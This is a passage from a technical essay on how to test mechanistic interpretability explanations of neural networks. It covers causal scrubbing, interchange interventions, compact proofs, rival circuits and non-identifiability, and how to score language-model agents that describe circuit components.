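| DAS | 74 (84) | 88 (99) | 52 (66) |
| Selected neurons | 69 (82) | 85 (100) | 52 (64) |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 55 (67) | 74 (94) | 41 (60) |
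| Whole activation vector | 47 (72) | 68 (100) | 35 (46) |

DAS had the best averages overall, which is unsurprising because only DAS uses the hypothesised algorithm to build its features, while the neuron and autoencoder methods use it only to choose among existing ones. The autoencoder features did worse than ordinary neurons. High scores also need to be compared with a baseline. For the answer letter, moving the whole activation vector scored 100% in the best layer, so the perfect score for selected neurons there doesn't show that they isolate the letter from everything else. The position scores are better evidence of a separate variable, since DAS beat the whole vector by 12 points even in the best layer.

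The carry hypothesis did badly. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, a successful swap would remove the carry and change the answer from 42 to 32. Llama reached only the scores above, and Gemma-2 2B did no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that rotations can't isolate. The low scores fit both explanations, which have very different implications.

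For IOI, they refitted Wang and colleagues' formula and used it as the algorithm, with the repeated name's position and identity as variables. When they could move only whole heads, the best match assigned position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and identity to head 8.10. DAS, which could select directions within the heads, predicted the logit difference better. For position, its mean squared error was 1.93, compared with 2.26 for whole heads, or typical errors of about 1.4 and 1.5 logits. The improvement is small, and the remaining error is large given that the average logit difference in the original study was 3.56.

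The benchmark drops every pair of inputs in which the model gets either one wrong. Passing is therefore evidence about how the model reaches correct answers, but the explanation may still fail on inputs the model gets wrong, as several IOI circuits did.

### Causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing in a 2022 post on the AI Alignment Forum. It changes everything that should not matter if the explanation is right and measures how much of the model's performance remains. An interchange intervention instead changes something that should matter and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

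Take the input 2 + 3 + 4 again, with the hypothesis that one state carries a + b, another carries c, and nothing else matters. The researcher reruns the network with these replacements:

- The state for a + b comes from a random input where a + b is also 5, such as 1 + 4 + 9.
- The state for c comes from a random input where c is also 4, such as 8 + 6 + 4.
- Every other activation comes from an unrelated random input.

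If the hypothesis is right, the answer is still 9. For a hypothesis with more steps, the researcher works backwards from the output and makes the same kind of replacement at each step. The score is calculated like normalised faithfulness, with the scrubbed network in place of the circuit and a baseline such as guessing in place of the empty circuit. Researchers can base it on accuracy or the model's loss, as Chan and colleagues did.

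Scrubbing would expose the missing ten in the addition example. If the network keeps the carry elsewhere, scrubbing replaces it with the carry from an unrelated input, and many answers will be wrong by ten. But scrubbing can pass a hypothesis that claims too much detail. Suppose someone proposes that the state stores a and b separately, when it holds only their sum. Scrubbing then takes replacements only from inputs with the same a and the same b, so the state hardly changes and the hypothesis passes. An interchange intervention on a alone would catch this error.

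Random replacements can also miss a harmful combination. Bushnaq and colleagues search for such combinations during training. For each input, their method marks some parts of the weights as unimportant, and an adversary looks for the combination of partial ablations to those parts that most disrupts the output. They do this to rule out a fake explanation in which every training input gets its own made-up component that yields the right output. Those components would reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly, but only as a lookup table with no connection to how the model works.

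Bushnaq and colleagues' own decomposition passes only a mild version of this test. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. So ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts changes the output drastically. They argue that total robustness would be the wrong goal, because a strong enough adversary can exploit random noise in circuits that are idle on a given input. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations people would realistically perform, but admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

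### Put the descriptions into the model

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions use activations that the network computed. A written description of a component's role only determines which activations to swap, so it can be vague and still pass. A stricter test replaces the real activations with values that someone predicts from the description alone.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They replaced one MLP layer of a language model with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to give similar outputs while using only a few of its features at a time. An automated pipeline described each feature, and another language model used the description and the surrounding text to predict how active the feature should be. Paulo and Belrose then replaced the real activations with these predictions and measured how much worse the model became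 at predicting text.

The damage was about the same as from setting the layer's output to zero, so the descriptions preserved almost none of what the layer contributed. Repeating the test with a sparse autoencoder gave similar results, and the paper concludes that the explanations need much more detail.

Descriptions that look accurate individually can fail when used together. Suppose a layer has 30,000 features and only 50 are active on a given token. If a predictor using the descriptions wrongly activates 0.5% of the inactive features, it adds about 150 false activations to the 50 real ones. A description such as "mentions of war" must therefore also make clear when the feature is inactive.

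This test checks only the descriptions of the parts, because the rest of the network still combines them. A poor result could also occur because the model making the predictions misapplied a good description. But a good result would be strong evidence for the descriptions, because the network receives only the information about each feature that someone could infer from its description.

### Derive a guarantee from the explanation

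The tests so far use only a sample of inputs, so the algorithm could fail on an input nobody tried. Compact proofs cover every input in a stated set. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed them in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list.

The proposed explanation for such a model is that its attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. To turn this into a proof, the researcher uses the weights to calculate the least attention the largest number can receive and the most the other numbers can distort the output.

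Suppose the largest number adds at least 10 times its share of the attention to the right answer's lead, and the other numbers together subtract at most 20 times theirs (these figures are also invented). On any list where the largest number gets at least 0.8 of the attention, the lead is at least 10 × 0.8 − 20 × 0.2 = 4, so the model is right. If the largest number gets only 0.6, the guaranteed lead is 10 × 0.6 − 20 × 0.4 = −2, so the proof can't show that the model is right on those lists, even if it is.

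The explanation is useful here because it reduces the number of cases to check. Four numbers from 0 to 63 can form about 16.8 million lists, but the attention bound requires checking only combinations of the last number (which sets the query), the largest number and one competitor, or about 262,000 cases. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

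If the calculation is sound, a wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, but it will produce a weak one. A correct but incomplete explanation may also produce a weak guarantee. Each step leaves small errors with no pattern that the proof can use, so the researcher must assume that they all combine to make the guarantee as weak as possible. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of these errors as a key obstacle.

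### Can a flexible enough map make anything pass?

Interchange intervention accuracy depends on a learned alignment map, which is a weakness that compact proofs avoid. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can take any form, almost any algorithm counts as an abstraction of almost any network that solves the same task. Their proof assumes that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that some state of each layer can produce each possible output.

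Roughly, the map itself can then carry out the algorithm. Because every input produces a distinct state, the map can compute the correct value of the algorithm's variable from that state. After the swap, the reverse map can convert the new values into whichever state produces the predicted output.

To see whether this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for IOI on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Its one intermediate variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, which determines the answer. They used a reversible neural network as the map and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so they can't have been using the algorithm.

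Rotations gave more sensible results. On the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task and became nearly perfect only at the end of training, which suggests that they were detecting something the model had learned. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally. They also note that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, so even these maps may have partly learned the task.

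One reply is that the flexible maps were overfitting. Sutter and colleagues report evidence for this themselves. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from training, a problem that new sentences with familiar names had not revealed. Researchers should therefore test an alignment on new content as well as new examples. The theorem still shows that an accuracy figure means little when a paper doesn't specify the map.

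Another reply is to restrict the maps. Geiger and colleagues discuss an older philosophical objection that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if the map between them is loose enough. They define implementation relative to a suitable class of maps, so a result for unrestricted maps does not make every claim of implementation trivial. They cite a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both matching, or both different). Researchers could not align the expected algorithm with sets of the network's neurons, but they could align it after rotating the network's activations.

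This answers the theorem, but someone still has to choose the class. Geiger and colleagues say that the choice should depend on what an explanation is for, and link it to generalisation and prediction. Restricting the map to rotations also means that the method will miss any variable that the network stores in another way. In 2025, they knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model, although there were examples in smaller networks.

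### Linear maps can mislead too

The problem remains even if the map is linear. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two directions that the model uses for unrelated purposes. One direction separates the inputs, and the other steers the output.

Suppose a state has two coordinates, g for the subject's gender (−1 for "man", +1 for "woman") and n for the verb (negative for "is", positive for "are"). Both nouns are singular, so n is −1 for both. The same state can be written as u = g and w = n − g, a linear and invertible change of coordinates. For "man", u = −1 and w = 0. Replacing u with its value for "woman", 1, and converting back gives n = w + u = 1. The model now predicts "are", as though it used the subject's gender to choose a plural verb, even though g never affects n in normal operation.

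Sutter and colleagues found this effect in Pythia 1B with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The example is harmless because no researcher would seriously propose that rule of grammar. But the same kind of map also located the carry variable in Llama-3.1 8B, where MIB's rotations had largely failed, and someone could easily have reported that as a success.

Further checks suggest that it wasn't one. When the researchers moved the model's states around the two-dimensional space they had found with the map, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. The model's normal states all lay in a region where the answer did not change. For a real feature, whether a verb's subject is singular or plural, the normal states already lay in the regions that matched their outputs. Deleting the two carry dimensions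 reduced addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The researchers could also use the carry information to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which would not be possible in a carrying algorithm.

The deletion result is weaker evidence than the rest, because other components may have compensated, as the backup name movers do in IOI. These results also don't show that Llama has no carry variable, since it may store one non-linearly. Researchers also disagree about what makes such a patch misleading. Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion in 2024, in which a patch works through a direction that the model normally ignores. Wu and colleagues replied that using an ignored direction does not by itself make the result false. Sutter and colleagues instead object to joining two causally unrelated directions,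 whether or not the model ignores either.

Before relying on a high interchange intervention accuracy, a researcher can run two control searches. The first repeats the search on a copy of the network with random weights. The second uses the trained network but looks for a variable that would not help with the task, such as a carry that adds seven. If either control scores about as well as the original search, the accuracy is not evidence for the proposed algorithm.

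## Check whether a rival explanation passes the same tests

Two incompatible explanations can both pass all the tests described so far. Identifiability, a term from statistics, means that the chosen criteria single out one explanation. For example, if we can measure only x + y, and the sum is 10, no amount of data will reveal x. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in networks so small that they could check nearly every candidate explanation.

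### Counting the explanations of a small network

One study trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation had to specify which logic gates the network uses and which neurons compute them.

They ran two searches. The first started with location. They listed every possible circuit, ran each one alone and kept those that made no errors. For each neuron in those circuits, they then listed every logic gate consistent with its activations. The second search started with the algorithm. They took a formula for XOR, searched for neurons that could hold its intermediate values and kept only matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

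The network had 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. In the other direction, the researchers tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each formula. The results show four kinds of non-uniqueness:

- Several circuits reproduce the behaviour.
- One circuit has several valid interpretations.
- Several algorithms align with the network.
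- One algorithm aligns with the network in several places.

A second XOR network shows how two interpretations can both pass. It had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. One circuit had four hidden neurons, here called P, Q, R and T, and 24 interpretations. Two of the 24 agree on what every hidden neuron computes:

| Inputs | P: not both inputs are 1 | Q: neither input is 1 | R: 0 only if P = 1 and Q = 0 | T: P or Q is 1 | Output |
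|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two interpretations differ only in the last step, where the output neuron computes "not R" in one and "T and not R" in the other. Both give the right output in every row because R and T are never 0 together. An intervention could separate them by running the network on 0, 1 with T's activation replaced by its value from 1, 1. The output would stay at 1 if the output neuron computes "not R" and become 0 if it computes "T and not R". The search kept both because it checked interpretations only against activations from ordinary inputs.

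Other interpretations come from changing the cut-off above which an activation counts as 1. P's activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when one is, and highest when neither is. P therefore computes "not both" with a cut-off of −0.003, as in the table, and "neither" with a cut-off of 0.321. Half of the 24 interpretations use the first cut-off and half use the second.

The totals are higher than the number of real rivals. In this second network, four of 56 XOR formulas aligned perfectly. Two of them, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are the same explanation in different notation, since they use the same neurons with 0 and 1 reversed. The two accounts of the output neuron, however, are real rivals because they predict different results for the same swap.

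### Does the problem go away in larger networks?

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

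Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This gives some hope for language models, which have to use the same components for many tasks. But the researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

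A circuit can score perfectly on the standard tests and still have thousands of rivals, so a researcher who claims to have found "the circuit" needs some further reason to think there is only one. This doesn't show that any published language-model circuit has that many rivals.

### Instability is a different problem

A researcher who repeats a circuit search with new prompts may get a different circuit. The cause could be non-identifiability or too small a sample. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) distinguishes non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data, from instability, which more data or better estimates might fix.

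Stability doesn't prove that a circuit is unique either. If two routes through a model work equally well and the search always keeps the one it finds first, it will return the same circuit every time and miss the other.

The researchers measured instability by first calculating the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. It often exceeded the mean when they used edge attribution patching, the fast approximation. A connection with an average score of 1 might therefore score 2.5 on one prompt and −0.5 on another, and a small change in the dataset can move it above or below the cut-off for inclusion.

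They then resampled each dataset 100 times and repeated the search with EAP-IG. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two 100-edge circuits with that index share about 72 edges.

New datasets gave a higher average, 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. Oddly, fresh prompts changed the circuits less than resampled ones did. The paraphrasing average also leaves out one of the three tasks, so the order of these averages doesn't reliably show which kind of change matters most.

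Changing the search settings had larger effects. On the year-completion task in Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, one setting gave a circuit with 28 edges and another gave one with 10. The two circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet they disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. The same comparison on IOI is less informative about rivals because every circuit there failed the test, disagreeing with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

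Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 resamples and treating 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

### Different edges may do the same job

A model may be using a single mechanism even when two searches reliably return different circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) tests this on a copying task, where the model has to continue a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The researchers sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training data and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

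Each circuit did almost as well on the other conditions as on the one used to find it. In the largest model, average accuracy was 88% on the circuit's own condition and 86% on the others. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the performance in every model but the smallest. The circuits had looked specialised because two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, and because the circuits for rare words had more edges in the four larger models.

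In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits for common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones, a difference the average does not show. The paper attributes this to the rarer-word circuits being larger and so containing more of what is needed for either band. A repeat with subject–verb agreement supports that explanation, because there the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the difference was reversed in four of the five models.

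A test that finds no specialisation is informative only if it could have found some. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on two rules. Depending on the first token, a model had to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Direct ablation confirmed that six of the models used attention heads for copying and MLP layers for the table. In those models, circuits transferred almost perfectly within a rule, but across rules their accuracy in choosing between the two rules' answers fell to 57.7%.

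Two other results are weaker than they look:

- The paper reports that edges specific to one band help the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. But in every model, adding these edges to the core shared by all conditions closed the whole gap to the full circuit. Elsewhere, the paper says that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The test probably included every edge outside the core, in which case it mostly repeats the transfer result.
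- Swapping internal states between bands at the last token almost always carried the answer across in the four larger models. But the best layers for this were late ones. By then the model may already have worked out the answer, and the swap would succeed even if it had used a different route for each band.

There is good evidence that these circuits can substitute for one another. It is less clear whether the model contains several working routes or ACDC makes arbitrary choices about which edges of one route to keep. The paper leaves this open but says that ablating several circuits together would help settle it. If two circuits are separate routes, ablating either one alone should do little damage, while ablating both should do a lot.

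### Test the edges, not only the nodes

Whether a researcher can detect rival explanations depends on how finely they test them. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections in the proposed circuit. Node-level evaluation ("source-level" in the paper) keeps every outgoing connection from any component that contributes a connection to the circuit.

Suppose that in one proposed circuit, head A sends information to head B, and in a rival circuit, A sends it to head C. If the circuits otherwise use the same sending components, node-level evaluation keeps both connections when testing either circuit, so the two must get the same score regardless of which is right.

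The extra connections can also raise a poor circuit's score. For the core edges shared by all five conditions, node-level evaluation raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest Pythia model and by 85 in the largest. A researcher who makes a claim about edges should therefore report the edge-level score and treat the node-level score as an upper bound.

### Three remedies

One remedy is to keep only the parts of a circuit that survive changes to the dataset. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) do this with any existing search method. They delete examples at random, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They certify a component as in the circuit if they can be confident that the search would include it more than, say, 95% of the time, and as out if the search would exclude it that often. They leave all other components out of the circuit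 without certifying them.

This gives a guarantee against small edits. Suppose each example has a 60% chance of deletion. If someone replaces one example, the change affects only the 40% of runs in which that example survives. The component's share of runs can therefore fall from 95% to no less than 55%, which is still a majority. With two replacements, at least one survives in 64% of runs, so the share could fall to 31%. In general, the guarantee covers r edits, where

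r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

Here τ is the required share of runs and p is the chance of deletion. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. Covering five edits at the same τ would require deleting about 89% of the examples in each run, which could leave too few to search if the dataset is small.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG. In image classifiers, certified circuits scored 94% on one difficult set of photographs, while the full model scored 7%. The image results are hard to interpret because each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100%.

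Certification addresses instability, but a different search method might still certify a different circuit from the same examples. The procedure can also discard something essential. If a model has two equally good routes and the search picks each in half of the runs, neither appears in 95% of runs, so the certified circuit omits both.

Another remedy is to group inputs empirically before looking for a shared circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes how Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for each IOI prompt separately and found that the circuits fell into families associated with the prompt templates. Averaging across families can hide a mechanism. If an edge has an effect of 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.5, and a cut-off of 0.6 removes it even though half the prompts depend on it.

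Grouping the prompts first avoids this, but the groups may not correspond to different mechanisms. The circuits for common and rare words also differed systematically, yet they were largely interchangeable. A researcher who groups prompts by their circuits should test each group's circuit on the other groups before claiming that the model treats the groups differently. Similar circuits don't show that the model treats the groups the same way either, because Franco and colleagues found that the same name mover can carry different signals in different templates. Several explanations may still fit within each group.

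The remaining remedy is a formal test of whether two explanations are different. Under one strict version, they are equivalent if each variable in one can be translated into a variable in the other so that matching interventions always give matching outputs. "Not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)" pass this test because swapping 0 and 1 translates one into the other. The two accounts of the XOR network's output neuron fail it on the swap of T.

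This removes duplicates from a list of rivals, but doesn't show which of the remaining explanations is right. It also requires both explanations to be written as algorithms with named variables, which few circuit papers provide. With 20 binary variables, there are more than a million combinations of values to check. A short explanation may also fail a strict test against a longer one only because it leaves out some steps, even when the two don't conflict.

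### Does there have to be one explanation?

On the pragmatic view, several explanations can be acceptable as long as each predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues point out that Wu and colleagues used this kind of argument to defend distributed alignment search against the criticism that its patches can be misleading. Méloux and colleagues also cite a precedent from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in terms of different entities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both.

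On the stricter view, a mechanistic explanation claims to describe what the network does, so two incompatible algorithms can't both be right, even if both are useful. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers who want a unique explanation could require it to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify whatever it leaves out. In the XOR example, someone who claims that the output neuron computes "not R" would then have to show that T makes no difference.

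Some of the disagreement disappears when the claims are worded carefully. If a model has two redundant routes to an answer, it is true of both that "this circuit can produce the answer". The explanations conflict only if each route is described as "the circuit that produces the answer". Explanations at different levels of detail need not conflict either.

The physics comparison doesn't cover the remaining cases. The two versions of mechanics predict the same result for every experiment, whereas the accounts of the XOR network predict different results when someone changes T. A pragmatist who only wants to predict outputs on ordinary inputs can keep both accounts, but one who plans to edit T needs to know which is right. The pragmatic standard therefore becomes stricter as the range of planned interventions grows.

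A defender of both accounts could reply that the swap creates a combination of activations that no ordinary input produces, so the result is weak evidence about normal operation. This is a fair reason to prefer tests on natural inputs when such tests exist. When only an artificial state separates two explanations, the researcher should report this and claim only what both explanations share.

### How to look for a rival

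1. Repeat the search. Use new prompts, and new random seeds if the method has any. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least three runs, keeping the edges that most of them select, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. This can be expensive, since its 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or nearly ten hours each. If the circuits differ, test each on the others' prompts.

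2. Build the strongest rival. For a circuit, use another search method, or block some of the original edges and search again for a circuit of similar size. For an algorithm, keep the components and write a different account of what they do. The rival should get the same data, the same tests and as much tuning as the favoured explanation. A random circuit is too easy to beat to count as a rival.

3. Find a case where the two disagree, and write down both predictions before running it. Natural inputs are the best place to start. If none separates the explanations, try an intervention.

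For IOI, the favoured account is that GPT-2 small discards the name that occurs twice. A rival is that it discards the name mentioned most recently. Both predict "Mary" for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and they make the same prediction whenever the repeated name comes last. Their predictions differ for "John was late. When John finally met Mary, he gave a drink to", where the favoured account predicts "Mary" and the rival predicts "John".

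An intervention can test the same difference inside the model. The researcher runs the original sentence but replaces the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with their outputs on "When Mary and Alice went to the store, John gave a drink to". In that second sentence, John is still the most recent name, but no name occurs twice. The favoured account predicts that the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" will shrink, while the rival predicts little change. If the preference shrinks only slightly, the model may use both rules, and the researcher should test a combined account before choosing either.

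## Judge explanations written by language models

Testing role claims and looking for rival explanations takes researchers a long time. Some groups now give this work to an agent, a language model that can write code, run it and choose its next step. The agent receives a circuit that somebody has already found and analyses one component at a time:

1. Observe: record the component's activations, attention or output on some prompts.
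2. Hypothesise: propose what the component computes.
3. Intervene: run a test, such as patching, that could refute the proposal.
4. Revise: if the test refutes the proposal, make another one and repeat.

A person deriving a role claim works in much the same way. But an agent can write a fluent description of every component even if none of its tests worked, and faster than people can check the descriptions. Reviewers therefore need a way to score them.

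### How scoring began

The first automated scores were for descriptions of single neurons. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) traces most current methods to a 2023 study by Bills and colleagues, in which GPT-4 described neurons in GPT-2 from the texts that activated them most. A language model then predicted each neuron's activations on new text from the description alone. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

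Detection is a simpler test. The model reads the description and a set of texts, then picks the texts that should activate the feature. If 50 of 100 texts activate the feature, and the model picks 45 of those and 10 others, it has classified 85% of the texts correctly.

Simulation takes little compute, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues cite evidence that it misses many of the ways a description can fail. Both methods also ignore the feature's effect on the output, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues added a test of that effect. Descriptions of circuit components are even harder to score, because someone has to know what the component contributes to the task.

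### Circuits built from known programs

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used transformers built to run known programs. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 small circuits with 163 components in total. For each circuit, a compiler turns a program into a transformer. Further training then makes the weights look more natural while keeping each step of the program in a known component. The researchers wrote a short note on each component's role and gave it one of five tags:

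- Mapper (72 components): transforms the information at a single position.
- Combiner (33): merges two or more signals.
- Aggregator (32): summarises several positions, for example as a count.
- Indicator (15): detects a yes-or-no property.
- Router (11): copies information from one position to another.

One program outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For "c x a", the outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The first MLP layer marks each "x", and head 1.2 averages the marks.

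Khan and colleagues built an agent called HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain) and ran it on this circuit with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent found that the MLP layer's output was very different for "x" but nearly identical across the other tokens. It proposed that the layer detects "x" and tested this by swapping the layer's outputs between "x" and "c". The model's answers changed almost exactly as if the tokens themselves had changed, so the agent kept the hypothesis.

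Head 1.2 was harder to describe. One description was right that it computes the running fraction but wrong that it attends mainly to the "x" positions. It attends equally to all the positions so far. A head that attended only to "x" would average nothing but marks of 1, so its output would be the same whether one token in ten or nine in ten was an "x". An agent planned to test this head by ablating it and checking whether the damage varied with the running fraction. Khan and colleagues count that plan as only partly sound, because it tests whether the head matters for the fraction but not where it attends.

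### What guessing would score

HyVE first describes each component in its own words, and sees the five tags only after it has analysed the whole circuit. It then writes a summary of the task. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged each description as wrong (0), partly correct (0.5) or correct (1), and the lower of the two scores counted. They also judged whether the summary was right. The results depended on which model ran the agent:

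| Model | Correct tags | Description quality | Correct task summaries | Code runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive when compared with guessing. Always guessing "mapper" would score 44% (72 of 163). The agent also knows each component's type from the start, and in this benchmark every MLP layer is a mapper, combiner or indicator, while every attention head is an aggregator or router. It could therefore score 64% (104 of 163) without any experiments by calling every MLP layer a mapper and every head an aggregator. Qwen scored only three points higher than that, and the best model scored 15 points higher.

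The task summaries are also weak evidence that the agent understood the circuit. HyVE is given five examples of the program's inputs and outputs, and is instructed to trust them if they conflict with the roles it has found. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same Claude model. Claude Code matched HyVE's 77% task accuracy on those tasks but ran a causal intervention in only 15 of them. In four of the 31, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the transformer.

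HyVE did fairly well without testing its hypotheses. With Claude, its initial hypotheses alone gave 73% correct tags and a description quality of 0.51, compared with 79% and 0.58 for the full procedure. With GPT-5.4, testing raised description quality only from 0.45 to 0.46. Khan and colleagues say nobody should accept an untested hypothesis as a mechanistic explanation, even if it turns out to be right. I agree, because outside a benchmark we can't check guesses against known answers.

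### Where the runs failed

The agents were good at forming hypotheses that followed from their observations. On a sample of 17 components, a human rater gave Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 an average of 1.94 out of 2 for this. Qwen scored 1.41, often because it added details it had not observed.

The agents had more trouble with testing. Human raters scored GPT-5.4's test plans highest, at 1.71 out of 2, compared with 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude. But nearly half of GPT-5.4's code runs crashed, so many of its good plans produced no evidence. Claude wrote reliable code but weaker plans. Common errors included arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions and token positions that were off by one.

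HyVE allows five attempts to run code at each stage and three hypotheses per component. If none of the three passes, it keeps the latest as a tentative explanation. It is also instructed to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation, so it may drop a correct hypothesis because of a programming error. Without a record of the tests, a reader can't tell a tentative explanation from one that passed.

Newer models have a similar weakness on a related task. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to find the best feature for a given concept, such as Portuguese text, among 131,072 features in Gemma-2 9B. The best agent's features scored 92.9 out of 100 for separating relevant from irrelevant texts, close to the experts' 98.9. But when the researchers amplified the chosen features to push the model's output towards the concept,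 the best agent's features scored 31.5 and the experts' scored 57.8. Tan and colleagues report that the agents could design useful comparisons but often misread the results.

### A circuit in Llama-3-8B

Circuits compiled from short programs are tidier than those in ordinary language models, so Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses, or appears to use, to add three numbers. They deliberately included some whose outputs indicate the right answer but have little effect on the model's answer. For example, projecting the output of the last MLP layer onto the vocabulary put the right answer among the top five tokens on 57% of prompts, but ablating the layer lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

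The researchers established the components' roles with their own interventions, and three people compared the agents' descriptions with those roles:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, but here it often treated a projection that favoured the answer as proof of a causal role. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the models, but this result shows that a good score on small, constructed circuits may not carry over to a natural one.

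Claude's analysis of head 16.1 shows how revision can help. The agent first proposed that this head is one of the main heads that carry the third number to the last token. Ablating the head had no effect on accuracy, so the agent then proposed that it is a backup for heads 15.3 and 15.31. Ablating all three confirmed this. In the researchers' own tests, accuracy was 41% without heads 15.3 and 15.31, and 12% when head 16.1 was also ablated. If the agent had stopped after the first ablation, it might have concluded that head 16.1 does nothing.

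### Published circuits as an answer key

Another way to score an agent is to compare its descriptions with published human analyses. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), Tal Haklay and colleagues tried this on six published circuits, including two for IOI (in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M) and one for tracking which object is in which box (in Llama-7B).

Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, called its tools an average of 14.2 times per component. They compared it with a one-shot baseline, in which the same model chose no experiments and wrote its descriptions from a fixed set of results, including attention patterns, vocabulary projections and patches from randomly chosen prompts. A judge, GPT-5, then matched each description to one of the published role descriptions for that circuit.

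The agent and the baseline scored about the same, and neither consistently matched the published analyses. Letting a model choose its own experiments might add little, but problems with the scoring could also be hiding a real difference.

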